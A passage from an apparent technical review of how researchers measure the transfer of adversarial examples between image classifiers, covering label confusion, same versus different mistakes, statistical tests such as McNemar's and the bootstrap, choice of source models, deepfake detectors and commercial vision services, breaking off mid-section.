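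Mopuri and colleagues applied both measures to the 10,000 photographs and four attacked networks of their rank experiment. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack generally caused the least semantic confusion, which fits their tiny effect on rank. The least-likely attack caused the most confusion among the attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image.

Universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to every image, caused strong confusion on both measures because they make a model assign most images to a small set of labels. With one such pattern added, GoogLeNet predicted only 17% of the 1,000 classes across 50,000 photographs.

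The two measures rank the networks differently. ResNet-152 had the least semantic confusion of the four and the most visual confusion. Part of this reversal may be an artefact, because each network's visual similarities come from its own weights. Mopuri and colleagues report a variance for these similarities across the four networks that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.02. They consider that very small, but the threshold is only 0.1, so a pair of classes could easily count as close in one network and distant in another.

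The measures can also give different results for a single error. DeepFool made GoogLeNet confuse brain coral with jackfruit, which have similar surface patterns. The error is severe by the semantic measure, with a similarity of 0.46, but not by the visual measure, because the visual similarity of 0.23 is well above the threshold.

Neither measure captures harm. Two mushrooms can be close in WordNet and look alike even though one is edible and the other is poisonous. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lets the user group the classes and counts only errors that cross from one group to another, so the user could put the two mushrooms in separate groups. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) measures the semantic error between the wrong label and the right one instead of using a yes-or-no threshold.

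For targeted attacks, Mopuri and colleagues suggest comparing the new label with the target class instead of the old label. A score of 1 then means the attack missed its target by a wide margin, so the attacker wants a low score. An attack that aims at one dog breed and produces another would score lower than a wide miss, though the targeted success rate counts both as failures.

### Most transferred labels were already near the top

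In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) checked which labels the victim models gave to adversarial examples that transferred. They used the seven networks and 19,025 correctly classified photographs from the related study of source images. PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack together produced 289,244 successful transfers.

In 71.1% of these transfers, the new label was one of the victim's five highest-ranked classes for the clean image. The true class ranked first, so the new label had ranked between second and fifth. A random wrong label would fall in that range 0.4% of the time. In 59.6% of the transfers, the new label had ranked second or third.

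They also used WordNet to check whether the new label stayed in the same group as the true class. The table lists some of their groups, with the share of wrong labels that would stay in the same group if chosen at random.

| Group | Classes | New label in group | Random labels | In victim's first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
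| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Motor vehicle | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% | 79.3% |
| Musical instrument | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% | 74.1% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

Photographs of dogs and their relatives have a large effect on the total number of successful transfers. The average canine photograph produced 21, compared with 15 for the average photograph in the set. About one in six of all successful transfers replaced one canine label with another.

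The last row shows why the new label's rank before the attack and its semantic distance are separate measurements. The victim almost never relabelled a mechanism as another mechanism, but nearly two thirds of the new labels were already in its top five before the attack. WordNet groups these objects by function, while a network can only classify them by appearance.

These percentages are probably higher than for most transfer attacks, because Ozbulak and colleagues stopped each attack once the image became adversarial. Stopping there favours classes that already ranked near the top, as it does with DeepFool. An attack that runs for a fixed number of steps can push the image further.

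Such plausible mistakes are still errors that the attack caused, since every network classified the clean photographs correctly, though Ozbulak and colleagues question whether they should count as adversarial successes. It is more reasonable to object to counting them the same as a dog labelled as a truck, which may be rare even under direct attack. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that robust networks trained on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, almost never made that mistake.

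### The same mistake or a different one

Comparing the victim's new label with the source's shows whether the attack misled both networks in the same way. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, call it a "same mistake" if the victim gives the same wrong label as the source and a "different mistake" if it gives another wrong label. They use the strictest version of the fooling rate, which equals the rate of same mistakes plus the rate of different mistakes.

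They tested single-step and ten-step attacks on three datasets with ten classes each. For every architecture they trained three networks, two of which started from identical weights. They also used earlier snapshots of the source as victims. In most of these tests, most of the victim's errors gave the same wrong label as the source.

The share of same mistakes and the overall fooling rate had a correlation above 0.99 across victims. A total nearly always correlates strongly with its largest part, so this is weaker evidence of a strong connection than Waseda and colleagues take it to be. More surprisingly, different mistakes made up around 20% of the results for single-step targeted attacks on STL-10, even when source and victim had the same architecture and starting weights. Larger perturbations produced more same mistakes but did not reduce the share of different ones.

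One experiment on CIFAR-10 has exact counts. The attack gave each of 5,000 images a random target class and used ten steps of PGD, first on ResNet-18 alone and then on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 together. VGG-16 was the victim.

| Result | ResNet-18 alone | With DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 correct | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Different mistakes | 250 | 216 |
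| Same mistakes | 426 | 842 |

With ResNet-18 alone as the source, 676 of the 4,586 examples that fooled it also fooled VGG-16 (14.7%). The two networks gave the same wrong label for 63% of these 676 examples. If VGG-16's labels had been chosen at random from the nine wrong ones, the networks would have agreed about 11% of the time.

Adding DenseNet-121 as a second source model raised the agreement to 80% and made shared mistakes much more common. The different-mistake rate, as Waseda and colleagues define it, also rose, from 5.5% to 7.2%. They report that different mistakes became less common, falling from 250 to 216, but that comparison doesn't account for how many fewer examples fooled ResNet-18 in the second test.

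Some researchers count an adversarial example as transferring only if both models make the same mistake. *Model Mimic Attack* (2024) defines a transferable example as one for which the two networks agree on the label both before and after the attack. By that definition, the transfer rate from ResNet-18 alone would be 9.3% instead of 14.7%.

Agreement is much lower when there are many similar classes to choose from. Waseda and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of 100 aircraft types, again with ResNet-18 as the source and VGG-16 as the victim. Across three targeted attacks, the victim gave the same wrong label as the source in 6.0% to 9.8% of its errors, well above the 1% expected from random labels.

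Untargeted attacks on these photographs often made both networks give the same wrong label, and even when the wrong labels differed, they tended to be aircraft from one manufacturer, such as Boeing. Waseda and colleagues see this as a sign that the perturbations contain patterns of specific classes. The ImageNet results allow a simpler explanation. If both networks rank the same aircraft second on the clean image, an attack that only lowers the true class's score will make both give that label. A researcher could test this by counting how often both networks already ranked the shared wrong label second on the clean image.

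Targeted attacks with random targets are better evidence because the target is seldom the second-ranked class. So the 63% agreement on CIFAR-10 is more informative than a high rate for an untargeted attack.

### Shared mistakes and shared features

The usual explanation for shared mistakes comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Photographs contain patterns that help predict the class, but people do not notice them and a small perturbation can change them. The paper calls these patterns "non-robust features". Networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar ones, so a perturbation that adds patterns typical of dogs can make several networks label the image "dog".

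This explains why two networks make the same mistake, but not why they make different ones. Waseda and colleagues suggest that one perturbation can contain patterns of two classes, and that networks weight them differently. To test this, they altered CIFAR-10's training images so that ResNet-18 would give one random label and VGG-16 another. This worked for both networks on 95% of the images. They then trained new networks on the altered images, using either the first set of random labels or the second. The labels had no relation to what the photographs showed, so a new network could learn to recognise ordinary photographs only from the added patterns.

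With the first set of labels, a new ResNet-18 classified 51.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly and a new VGG-16 classified 53.9%. With the second set, the figures were 10.2% and 71.0%. Waseda and colleagues describe all of these results as better than chance, but guessing would give 10%, which is indistinguishable from ResNet-18's 10.2%. This failure still fits their wider point, since VGG-16 learned a great deal from patterns that ResNet-18 could not use. Two models could therefore share features and still make different mistakes, though the researchers leave open whether other mechanisms are at work.

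Not every adversarial example relies on such features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and gave the attacked images to four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured how much the four networks' average output changed, relative to the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A change close to zero means the attack exploited a quirk of the one network it was made on.

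| Perturbation budget | Examples with a relative change below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

This measure uses transfer to detect shared features, so it cannot by itself show that shared features cause transfer. Crawford and colleagues therefore made examples designed not to transfer. After the random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, about 86% of these examples went back to their original label, while 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label. The examples that transfer thus behave more like real photographs of the target class.

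The results also suggest that a perturbation can affect features that both networks use and still leave the victim's top label unchanged. At 5/255, about 85% of Crawford and colleagues' examples noticeably changed the other networks' output. Waseda and colleagues' CIFAR-10 perturbations were about as large overall as a change of 4.6/255 to every pixel value, but about 85% of their examples left VGG-16's label correct. The comparison is loose because Crawford and colleagues used copies of one architecture, while Waseda and colleagues used two different ones.

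How widely networks share these features depends on their training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features that help networks trained on labelled images are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between these groups. If ResNet-18 and VGG-16 make the same mistake, that is evidence that similarly trained classifiers rely on common patterns, but it gives little reason to expect the same mistake from a network trained differently.

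## Comparing attacks and model pairs: sampling error, victim robustness and perturbation size

In *Investigating Top-$k$ White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, I-FGSM examples built on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 on 754 of 1,000 photographs with the cross-entropy loss and 758 with relative cross-entropy (RCE). The true class's mean rank was 34 with cross-entropy and 72 with RCE. The paper gives no error bars, but judging from its numbers, chance could easily explain RCE's four extra successes and almost certainly doesn't explain the gap in rank.

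### Chance differences in fooling rates

A different set of 1,000 photographs would have given a slightly different fooling rate. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For a rate $p$ measured on $N$ randomly chosen photographs, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For a rate of 75% measured on 1,000 photographs, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a rate within two standard errors of the long-run value, so a measured 75% is compatible with a long-run rate of about 72% to 78%. If two attacks used separate sets of 1,000 photographs, the standard error of the difference between them would be 1.9 points, nearly five times RCE's lead of 0.4 points. Distinguishing a lead that small from sampling error would require about 90,000 photographs per attack, and ImageNet's validation set has only 50,000.

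Researchers usually run both attacks on the same photographs, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Only the photographs on which one attack succeeds and the other fails matter, because the rest favour neither attack. If the attacks are equally good, each of these photographs is equally likely to favour either one. McNemar's test, the standard test for this situation, calculates the probability that equally good attacks would split these photographs at least as unevenly as observed.

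The table shows two invented cases. In both, attack A fools the victim on 750 of 1,000 photographs and attack B on 770.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only B succeeds | 40 | 160 |
| Only A succeeds | 20 | 140 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Probability of a split this uneven by chance | 1.3% | 27% |

The same two fooling rates are good evidence for attack B in case 1 and very weak evidence in case 2. A reader who has only the rates can't tell which case applies.

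RCE's lead over cross-entropy on DenseNet-121 is not statistically significant, whichever photographs the two losses disagreed on. The pattern most favourable to RCE is that it succeeded on all 754 photographs on which cross-entropy succeeded, plus four more. Even then, if the two losses were equally effective, all four disagreements would favour the same loss one time in eight.

A larger lead in the same paper may or may not be statistically significant. With ResNet-50 again as the source, I-FGSM fooled MobileNet-v2 on 773 photographs with cross-entropy and on 798 with RCE. This lead of 25 is significant at the usual 5% level only if there were about 150 or fewer photographs on which just one of the two losses fooled the model. The actual number could be anywhere from 25 to 429.

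Large benchmarks can also show differences between attacks that are due to chance. The 27 gradient-based attacks tested by Wang and colleagues form 351 pairs. If all 27 were equally good, about 18 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level, so a narrow win picked from a long table needs stronger evidence than one found in a comparison planned in advance.

### Uncertainty in mean and median ranks

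The standard error of a mean rank depends on how widely the individual ranks vary, which papers seldom report. Sometimes the means alone are enough, because no rank can exceed 1,000. The two ranks of one image can differ by at most 999 places. They also can't differ by more than the total number of places that the true class fell under the two attacks. If $d$ is the difference for one image, the average of $d^2$ is therefore at most

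$$999 \times \big((34.2 - 1) + (72.1 - 1)\big) \approx 104{,}000$$

The standard error of the gap is therefore at most about 10 places, whatever the individual ranks were. The gap is 38 places, or at least 3.7 standard errors, so RCE does push the true class further down on photographs like these.

The same calculation is inconclusive for the targeted test on MobileNet-v2, where the Poincaré-triplet loss had a mean rank of 53 and cross-entropy had one of 43. The standard error could be almost as large as this 10-place gap or much smaller, and we would need the individual ranks to tell which.

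A researcher who has those ranks can use the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the old one:

1. Draw 1,000 images at random from the 1,000 in the test, putting each one back, so that some come up several times and others never.
2. For every image drawn, take both attacks' ranks together, which keeps the comparison paired.
3. Compute the difference between the two means, or the two medians.
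4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% interval.

The bootstrap is useful for ranks because their distribution is very skewed. Suppose an untargeted attack leaves the true class in 1st place on 480 images and moves it to 5th on 300, 50th on 170 and 600th on 50. The mean rank is 40.5, and the 50 images at rank 600 contribute 30 of that 40.5. Resampled sets contain from about 37 to 64 of these images, so the interval for the mean runs from 33 to 49.

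The median is 5, but 48% of the images have a rank of 1. In about one in ten resampled sets, more than half the images have a rank of 1, so the median drops to 1. The median's 95% interval therefore runs from 1 to 5, though the resampled medians almost never fall between those two values. Adding and subtracting two standard errors would not show this.

These intervals account only for variation in which photographs were sampled. Different pretrained weights, another random seed or a new victim model could change the result by much more.

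### What an average over victims hides

Two attacks in the 2026 benchmark, PI-FGSM and GI-FGSM, have the same average fooling rate but very different results on individual victims. PI-FGSM spreads any change that exceeds the budget over neighbouring pixels. GI-FGSM takes several large trial steps to set its momentum before the attack begins.

| Victim | PI-FGSM | GI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.9% | 72.6% |
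| Inception-v3 | 57.9% | 49.1% |
| PiT | 16.9% | 29.5% |
| Swin | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| HGD | 35.3% | 25.1% |
| DiffPure | 38.3% | 16.6% |
| Average over all 13 | 44.7% | 44.7% |

Of the gaps on single victims in the table, only the one on VGG-16 could plausibly be due to chance. GI-FGSM is clearly better against the two transformers, and PI-FGSM is clearly better against the two defences. The tie depends on how many victims of each kind the benchmark includes, and adding two more transformers would put GI-FGSM ahead.

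Averaging ranks over victims can be even more misleading, because the victim with the largest ranks dominates. In the 2022 targeted tests, MI-DI-TI with RCE left the target class at mean ranks of 4.5, 7.8, 3.7 and 31 on four victims and 157 on Inception-v3. The average of the five is 41, far from the result on most of the victims, and over three quarters of it comes from Inception-v3.

### Success against distortion

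Even on a single victim, a fooling rate depends on both how well the perturbation suits that network and how easily any perturbation would fool it. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) argue in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* that this makes the success rate an unfair measure of transfer. In their example, an attack from a robust source on a weak victim has a high success rate because fooling the source takes a large perturbation, and one that large would fool the victim anyway. The rate is low when the weak network is the source and the robust one is the victim. Neither rate shows whether the source supplied a good direction for changing the image.

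The first half of this argument applies less to tests with a fixed budget, because the budget limits the perturbation even when the source is robust. But perturbations within the same budget still differ in overall size, as those of FGSM and I-FGSM do, and every attack still succeeds more often against a weak victim.

Maho and colleagues therefore use only the direction of the perturbation. They scale it up or down until it is just large enough to fool the victim, and record its distortion:

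$$D = \frac{\lVert x_{adv} - x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values. Changing every value by 16 gives a distortion of 16. Plotting the share of images that fool the victim at each distortion gives a curve, which they compare with two others for the same victim. One is for direct attacks that use the victim's own gradients. The other is for query-based attacks, which use no source model and instead send the victim up to 2,000 altered images, observing only its labels. On CoatLite-small, a small transformer, the direct attacks reached 50% success at a distortion of 0.19 and the query-based attacks at 9.7.

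Their score is a ratio of areas between these curves. It simplifies to a ratio of average distortions:

$$T = \frac{\bar{D}_{query} - \bar{D}_{transfer}}{\bar{D}_{query} - \bar{D}_{direct}}$$

A score of 1 means the transfer attack needs no more distortion than a direct attack, and 0 means it needs as much as a query-based attack. If the average distortion is 10 for query-based attacks, 4 for transfer attacks and 1 for direct attacks, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. The score is negative if the transfer attack needs more distortion than the query-based attack.

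Because the score uses averages, a few bad images can lower it a lot, just as a few extreme ranks can raise a mean rank. Maho and colleagues tested 100 images, so with the averages in this example, one image that needs a distortion of 100 instead of 10 lowers the score by 0.1. Such cases do occur. One of their illustrations shows an image of a tram that needed a distortion of 128.7 with the worst source.

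Like rank, distortion distinguishes between attacks that all change the top label. Rank measures how far the true class falls at one perturbation size, while distortion measures how large the perturbation must be before the true class loses first place. Measuring distortion requires only predicted labels, but finding that size takes several queries per image.

### Choosing source models

Maho and colleagues used 48 ImageNet networks as sources and victims, and excluded sources whose architecture resembled the victim's. The table gives the average scores for DI. For "most similar", they compared the source's and victim's labels on 200 clean images. For "best on other models", they chose the source whose perturbation needed the least distortion to fool the other available models. Their method, FiT, multiplies these two measures.

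| How the attacker picks sources | One source | Three sources |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Most similar to the victim | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Best on other models | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| FiT | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Best possible choice | 0.52 | 0.72 |

With one randomly chosen source model, DI needs more distortion on average than a query-based attack. Maho and colleagues conclude that the threat from transfer is smaller than researchers had thought. That is fair as far as distortion goes, but the query-based attacks used 2,000 queries per image, so an attacker who can send only a few images can't use them. The transfer scores somewhat understate the distortion needed, because they are calculated as if the attacker finds exactly the smallest perturbation that works.

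In these results, the choice of source matters more than the choice between the two better attacks. With the best source for each image, DI scores 0.52 and TAIG, an attack that averages gradients along a path to the image, scores 0.46. Switching DI to a random source lowers its score by 0.68. The source that is best overall is typically the best for only about 60% of images. Using more sources does not make up for choosing them at random. Against one victim, three networks picked by FiT scored 0.56 and twenty random ones scored 0.47.

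An organisation that tests its own model doesn't know which source model an attacker will use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testing every possible source is infeasible and recommend a mixture of similar and dissimilar ones. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks' internal activations relate the same inputs to each other. They call for more than two sources, preferably five or more, with at least one above a CKA of about 0.55 and one below about 0.35.

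Cox and Bunzel report no experiments, but the 2023 results support part of their advice, since similar networks tended to be better sources. Among the exceptions, ConViT transferred exceptionally well to Twins despite a very different architecture, and a test with only similar sources could miss a case like that. The thresholds are less convincing. They write that most convolutional networks have a CKA between 0.32 and 0.57, so few would qualify as similar at 0.55. They also suggest that five sources give greater statistical significance, but five is a very small sample of the networks an attacker could use. The organisation should report each source separately, since an attacker who chooses well will do better than the average.

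### Damage relative to a direct attack

Gu and colleagues list two further measures in their survey, next to the fooling rate and class rank. Both come from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*. The first divides the damage done by the transferred perturbation by the damage of attacking the victim directly with the same budget:

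$$\alpha_1(x) = \frac{\ell\big(f_v(x),\, f_v(x + \delta_s)\big)}{\ell\big(f_v(x),\, f_v(x + \delta_v)\big)}$$

where $f_v$ is the victim's full output, $\delta_s$ the perturbation made on the source, $\delta_v$ the one made on the victim, and $\ell$ a measure of how far apart two outputs are. The researcher averages this over all images. It lies between 0 and 1 if the direct attack finds the most damaging perturbation possible, but a weak direct attack can push it above 1.

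Suppose that, in the cat example, copy A came from a source model and copy B from a direct attack on the victim. Measured by the straight-line distance between the lists of logits, copy A moved the output by 2.35 and copy B moved it by 5.07, a ratio of 0.46.

Unlike a rank, this ratio adjusts for the victim's fragility, because a fragile victim increases both the numerator and the denominator. It also measures changes across all classes relative to the victim's clean output, not the true label, so an attack that made the victim more certain of "cat" would count as damage. Liang and colleagues interpret $\alpha_1$ as how often an attack transfers, but an average of 0.5 could mean full damage on half the images or half the damage on all of them.

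The second measure, $\alpha_2$, concerns the direction in which the outputs change. For each pair of images, the researcher finds the cosine of the angle between the source's two output changes, and the same for the victim's. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Then

$$\alpha_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\theta_s(x_1, x_2)\,\cos\theta_v(x_1, x_2)\big]$$

$\alpha_2$ is high when images that push the source's output in similar directions also push the victim's output in similar directions. The directions can differ between the two networks. If the source's output always moves towards "lynx" where the victim's moves towards "toaster", $\alpha_2$ can still be high, although the two networks make different mistakes. It does not depend on the size of the change or the rank of any class.

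Values of $\alpha_2$ are hard to interpret without a reference point. If a perturbation changed every image's output in the same direction within each network, $\alpha_2$ would be 1, even if the two networks' directions were unrelated. If the output changes fell equally often in ten perpendicular directions, comparing a network with itself would give only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. The values of 0.19 to 0.24 that Liang and colleagues measured on five CIFAR-10 networks may therefore show more agreement than they seem to.

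Liang and colleagues designed both measures to predict how well a trained network adapts to a new task. On those five networks, $\alpha_1$ separated the two best from the other three. But it was slightly higher for a simple fully connected network (0.346) than for AlexNet (0.337), even though AlexNet adapted far better (55% accuracy compared with 28%). A practical drawback of using either measure for adversarial transfer is that it requires the victim's full output, and $\alpha_1$ also requires the victim's gradients for a strong direct attack.

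### A larger budget with almost no effect

The medical-imaging study *Beyond Attack Success Rate* covers 3,500 combinations of dataset, attack, budget, source and victim. Attack success had a correlation of 0.03 with the overall size of the perturbation. It also correlated weakly with two measures of image quality, peak signal-to-noise ratio (−0.04) and structural similarity (−0.11). Making the budget 16 times as large raised transfer between convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%, while transfer between transformers stayed within 91.4% to 92.8%. The study concludes that success and perturbation size measure quite different aspects of an attack.

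The victims' errors on clean images may explain much of this. The networks had ImageNet weights and no further training on medical images, and the study doesn't report their clean accuracy. A network that guessed at random among the nine tissue types in one of the datasets would be wrong 89% of the time without any attack. The six attacks that use a single source model all transferred at nearly the same rate, between 80.5% and 81.4%, although they include FGSM and much stronger methods. Weak attacks on the benchmark's AT model also transferred at nearly equal rates, probably because it made most of its errors without any attack. Testing the medical images with a perturbation budget of zero would show whether that happened here too.

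The correlations also pool very different cases. In 980 of the 3,500 combinations, the source and the victim are the same network, so those combinations don't measure transfer. Average transfer between convolutional networks ranges from 52.8% on one dataset to 95.4% on another, which would hide a modest effect of perturbation size in the pooled data. A curve of success against perturbation budget for each pair of networks would be a better test. The strong correlations among the image measures are less informative than they look, because the signal-to-noise ratio is calculated directly from perturbation size.

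The study is right that attacks with equal success rates can differ greatly in how much they visibly distort the image. But it provides weak evidence that perturbation size hardly affects transfer, especially since larger perturbations sharply raised error rates in the earliest experiments on handwritten digits.

### What to report

Other researchers can recompute the fooling rate and the class rank, and check whether a difference is real, if a paper states:

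- **Models:** the exact weights of every source and victim, with the image size and preprocessing.
- **Images:** an identifier for each photograph, its true class and, for targeted attacks, its target class.
- **Attack:** the loss, perturbation budget, step size, number of steps, number of image copies per step and random seed.
- **Saved examples:** the file format and the overall size of each perturbation.
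- **Outputs:** every network's logits for each image before and after the attack, or at least its top label and the rank of the true or target class, with the rule for ties.
- **Counting:** which images each metric includes and each victim's error rate on the clean images.
- **Comparisons:** separate results for every source and victim, with the number of images on which only one of two attacks succeeded and an interval for each difference in rank.

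Full logits at 32-bit precision for 1,000 images and 1,000 classes take about 4 megabytes per network and attack, so file size is seldom a reason to leave them out.

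## Measuring transfer when the victim has few classes or gives no full ranking

Class rank is most useful when the victim model has many classes and the researcher can see all of its scores. Many victims do not meet these conditions. A deepfake detector has only two classes, an image-labelling service returns a handful of labels, and a chatbot that describes pictures has no fixed classes.

### Two classes

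With two classes, the true class ranks either first or second, so its mean rank is 1 plus the error rate and adds no further information. In the deepfake study by Mamede and colleagues, the two attacks had average success rates of 7.21% and 19.52% on fakes that the detectors originally caught. The mean ranks would be 1.07 and 1.20.

With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are also the same, because there is only one wrong label. Cross-entropy, the CW loss and RCE each push the true class's logit down and the other logit up by equal amounts. Plain I-FGSM uses only the sign of the pixel gradient, so all three losses produce the same image. On ImageNet, by contrast, switching from CW to RCE raised the true class's mean rank sixfold.

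The detector's score gives a graded measure that rank can't. Mamede and colleagues define a margin,

$$m(x) = \ln\frac{p(x)}{1 - p(x)} - \ln\frac{\tau}{1 - \tau}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the image is fake and $\tau$ is the detector's decision threshold. The detector labels the image fake if the margin is zero or more. An attack that cuts the margin from 4 to 0.1 has nearly succeeded, but the success rate and the rank both treat it as a complete failure. The threshold also matters for anyone who computes ranks from raw scores. If $\tau$ is 0.3, the detector labels an image with a 40% probability of being fake as fake, although "authentic" has the higher score.

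The success rate was enough for the study's main findings about the choice of source model. The 60 detectors combine six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training data. Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that shared one of these properties with pairs that did not, holding the other properties fixed. They used AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and CW-EOT, which optimises the perturbation over small random rotations, shifts and noise. The table gives the increase in success rate, in percentage points.

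| Shared by source and victim | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family only | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The best source therefore depends on the attack: an attacker using AutoAttack gains most from copying the victim's architecture, while one using CW-EOT gains more from matching its pretraining or training data. Mamede and colleagues found that, on average, 96.4% of the fakes had at least one version that fooled the victim, counting versions made with either attack and any other detector as the source. They trained each configuration only once, so some of the differences could come from chance in training.

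A single error rate can hide the direction of the errors, and rank doesn't show it either. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested commercial services that classify faces as male or female and reported the two directions separately. Baidu's service misclassified more of the altered photographs of men than Alibaba's did (11.7% against 4.9%), but fewer of those of women (6.9% against 8.2%).

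### Ten classes

With ten classes, the true class's rank adds information beyond the fooling rate, though the rank can take only ten values. *Investigating Top-$k$ White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* tested the momentum attack (MI) on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 as the source model. The table gives the fooling rate and the true class's mean rank.

| Victim | CW | Cross-entropy | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|
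| ResNet-20 | 99.7%, rank 6.0 | 99.5%, rank 6.2 | 99.1%, rank 8.2 |
| ResNet-56 | 99.7%, rank 6.1 | 99.4%, rank 6.3 | 99.1%, rank 8.0 |
| VGG-19 | 98.4%, rank 5.0 | 98.4%, rank 5.2 | 96.1%, rank 6.8 |
| DenseNet | 99.6%, rank 6.8 | 99.2%, rank 6.8 | 98.7%, rank 8.5 |

RCE has the lowest fooling rate and the highest mean rank on every victim. On ResNet-20, it fools the model slightly less often than cross-entropy, but its fooling rate averaged over $k = 2$ to $k = 9$ is 78%, compared with 53% for cross-entropy. A difference of two places in rank is therefore large on this scale.

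Mean ranks are hard to compare across datasets with different numbers of classes. On CIFAR-100, RCE gives the true class a mean rank of 48.3 on ResNet-20, which is twice cross-entropy's 24.3 but just short of the chance level of 50.5. On CIFAR-10, RCE's mean rank of 8.2 is only 1.3 times cross-entropy's, but it is well past the chance level of 5.5.

Rank adds less for the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. With cross-entropy, the target class came first on 93.4% of images for ResNet-20, and its mean rank was 1.11. Its average rank among the failures was therefore about 2.7. Most failures were near misses, but the top-one rate already describes the result well because there were few failures and only ten possible ranks.

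### Image services that return a few labels

Mao and colleagues also tested object recognition on Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. They built adversarial examples from 200 photographs in ten ImageNet classes, using 180 combinations of source model, training method and attack. The perturbation budget was about 26/255, and they acknowledge that some of the noise was visible.

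They found two ambiguities in deciding whether an attack had worked. The first is that a service can return several correct labels. For a photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" with a score of 91.7%, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. The true class ranked third without any attack, even though all three labels were correct. The scores add up to more than 100% because these labels, unlike ImageNet's classes, are not mutually exclusive, so even a complete ranking would be hard to interpret.

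The second ambiguity is that the source and the service use different names. The service may return "gun" where the source has the class "weapon", or "sports" where the source has "baseball". It may also use another language, as in Mao and colleagues' example of a service that labels a microphone in Chinese.

For the first problem, Mao and colleagues ignored labels below a minimum score. They set this threshold for each service to remove as many low-scoring labels as possible without losing much accuracy on clean images. For the second, they read each service's answers to the clean images and made a dictionary of acceptable labels for every class. The entry for "baseball" includes "Baseball Bat", "Team Sport" and "Athlete".

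An adversarial example counts as misclassified if no acceptable label for the true class remains above the threshold. It counts as matched if the answer includes an acceptable label for the wrong class that the source model predicted. The table gives the average rates for examples built on ResNet sources.

| Service | Score threshold | Misclassified | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 50% | 23.2% | 10.0% |
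| Baidu | 10% | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 50% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 10% | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These rates resemble the untargeted and targeted success rates, except that one answer can contain both the true class and the wrong one. For Alibaba, the matching rate was 3.3 points higher than the misclassification rate, so this happened on at least 3.3% of the examples. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. A pretrained source model lowered the misclassification rate by about 2 points and raised the matching rate by about 2.

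Both rates depend on the dictionary. If it leaves out an acceptable label, the measured misclassification rate is too high and the matching rate too low. If it includes labels that are too broad, the misclassification rate is too low and the matching rate too high. Both rates also depend on the threshold, because raising it removes correct and incorrect labels alike. Mao and colleagues warn against using these numbers to compare the services' security in general. Reporting both rates at several thresholds would at least show how much they depend on the threshold.

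Mao and colleagues argue that their matching rates contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that targeted examples almost never transfer. The comparison is weak because Liu and colleagues chose target classes far in meaning from the true class, whereas Mao and colleagues used whatever label the source model gave, even for untargeted attacks. Broad dictionary entries could also produce matches on clean images. The entry for "engine" includes "Car" and "Van", so an unaltered photograph of a van could match it.

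A test where the source and victim have different label sets is closer to a real attack than one where they share all 1,000 classes. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* argues that testing only between models trained on the same dataset has probably made transfer look easier than it is.

### Ranks beyond the end of the list

If a service returns only ten labels and the true class is not among them, the true class could rank 11th or 5,000th. Statisticians call such a value censored because only a limit on it is known. Dropping these images from the average would remove the attack's greatest successes, and giving them all a rank of 11 would understate the attack's effect.

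Suppose a service always returns its top ten of 1,000 classes, and a researcher tests an untargeted attack on 1,000 images. After the attack, the true class is first on 300 images, third on 300, eighth on 100 and missing from the top ten on 300.

| Statistic | What the list shows |
|---|---|
| Top-one fooling rate | 70% |
| Fooling rate at 5 | 40% |
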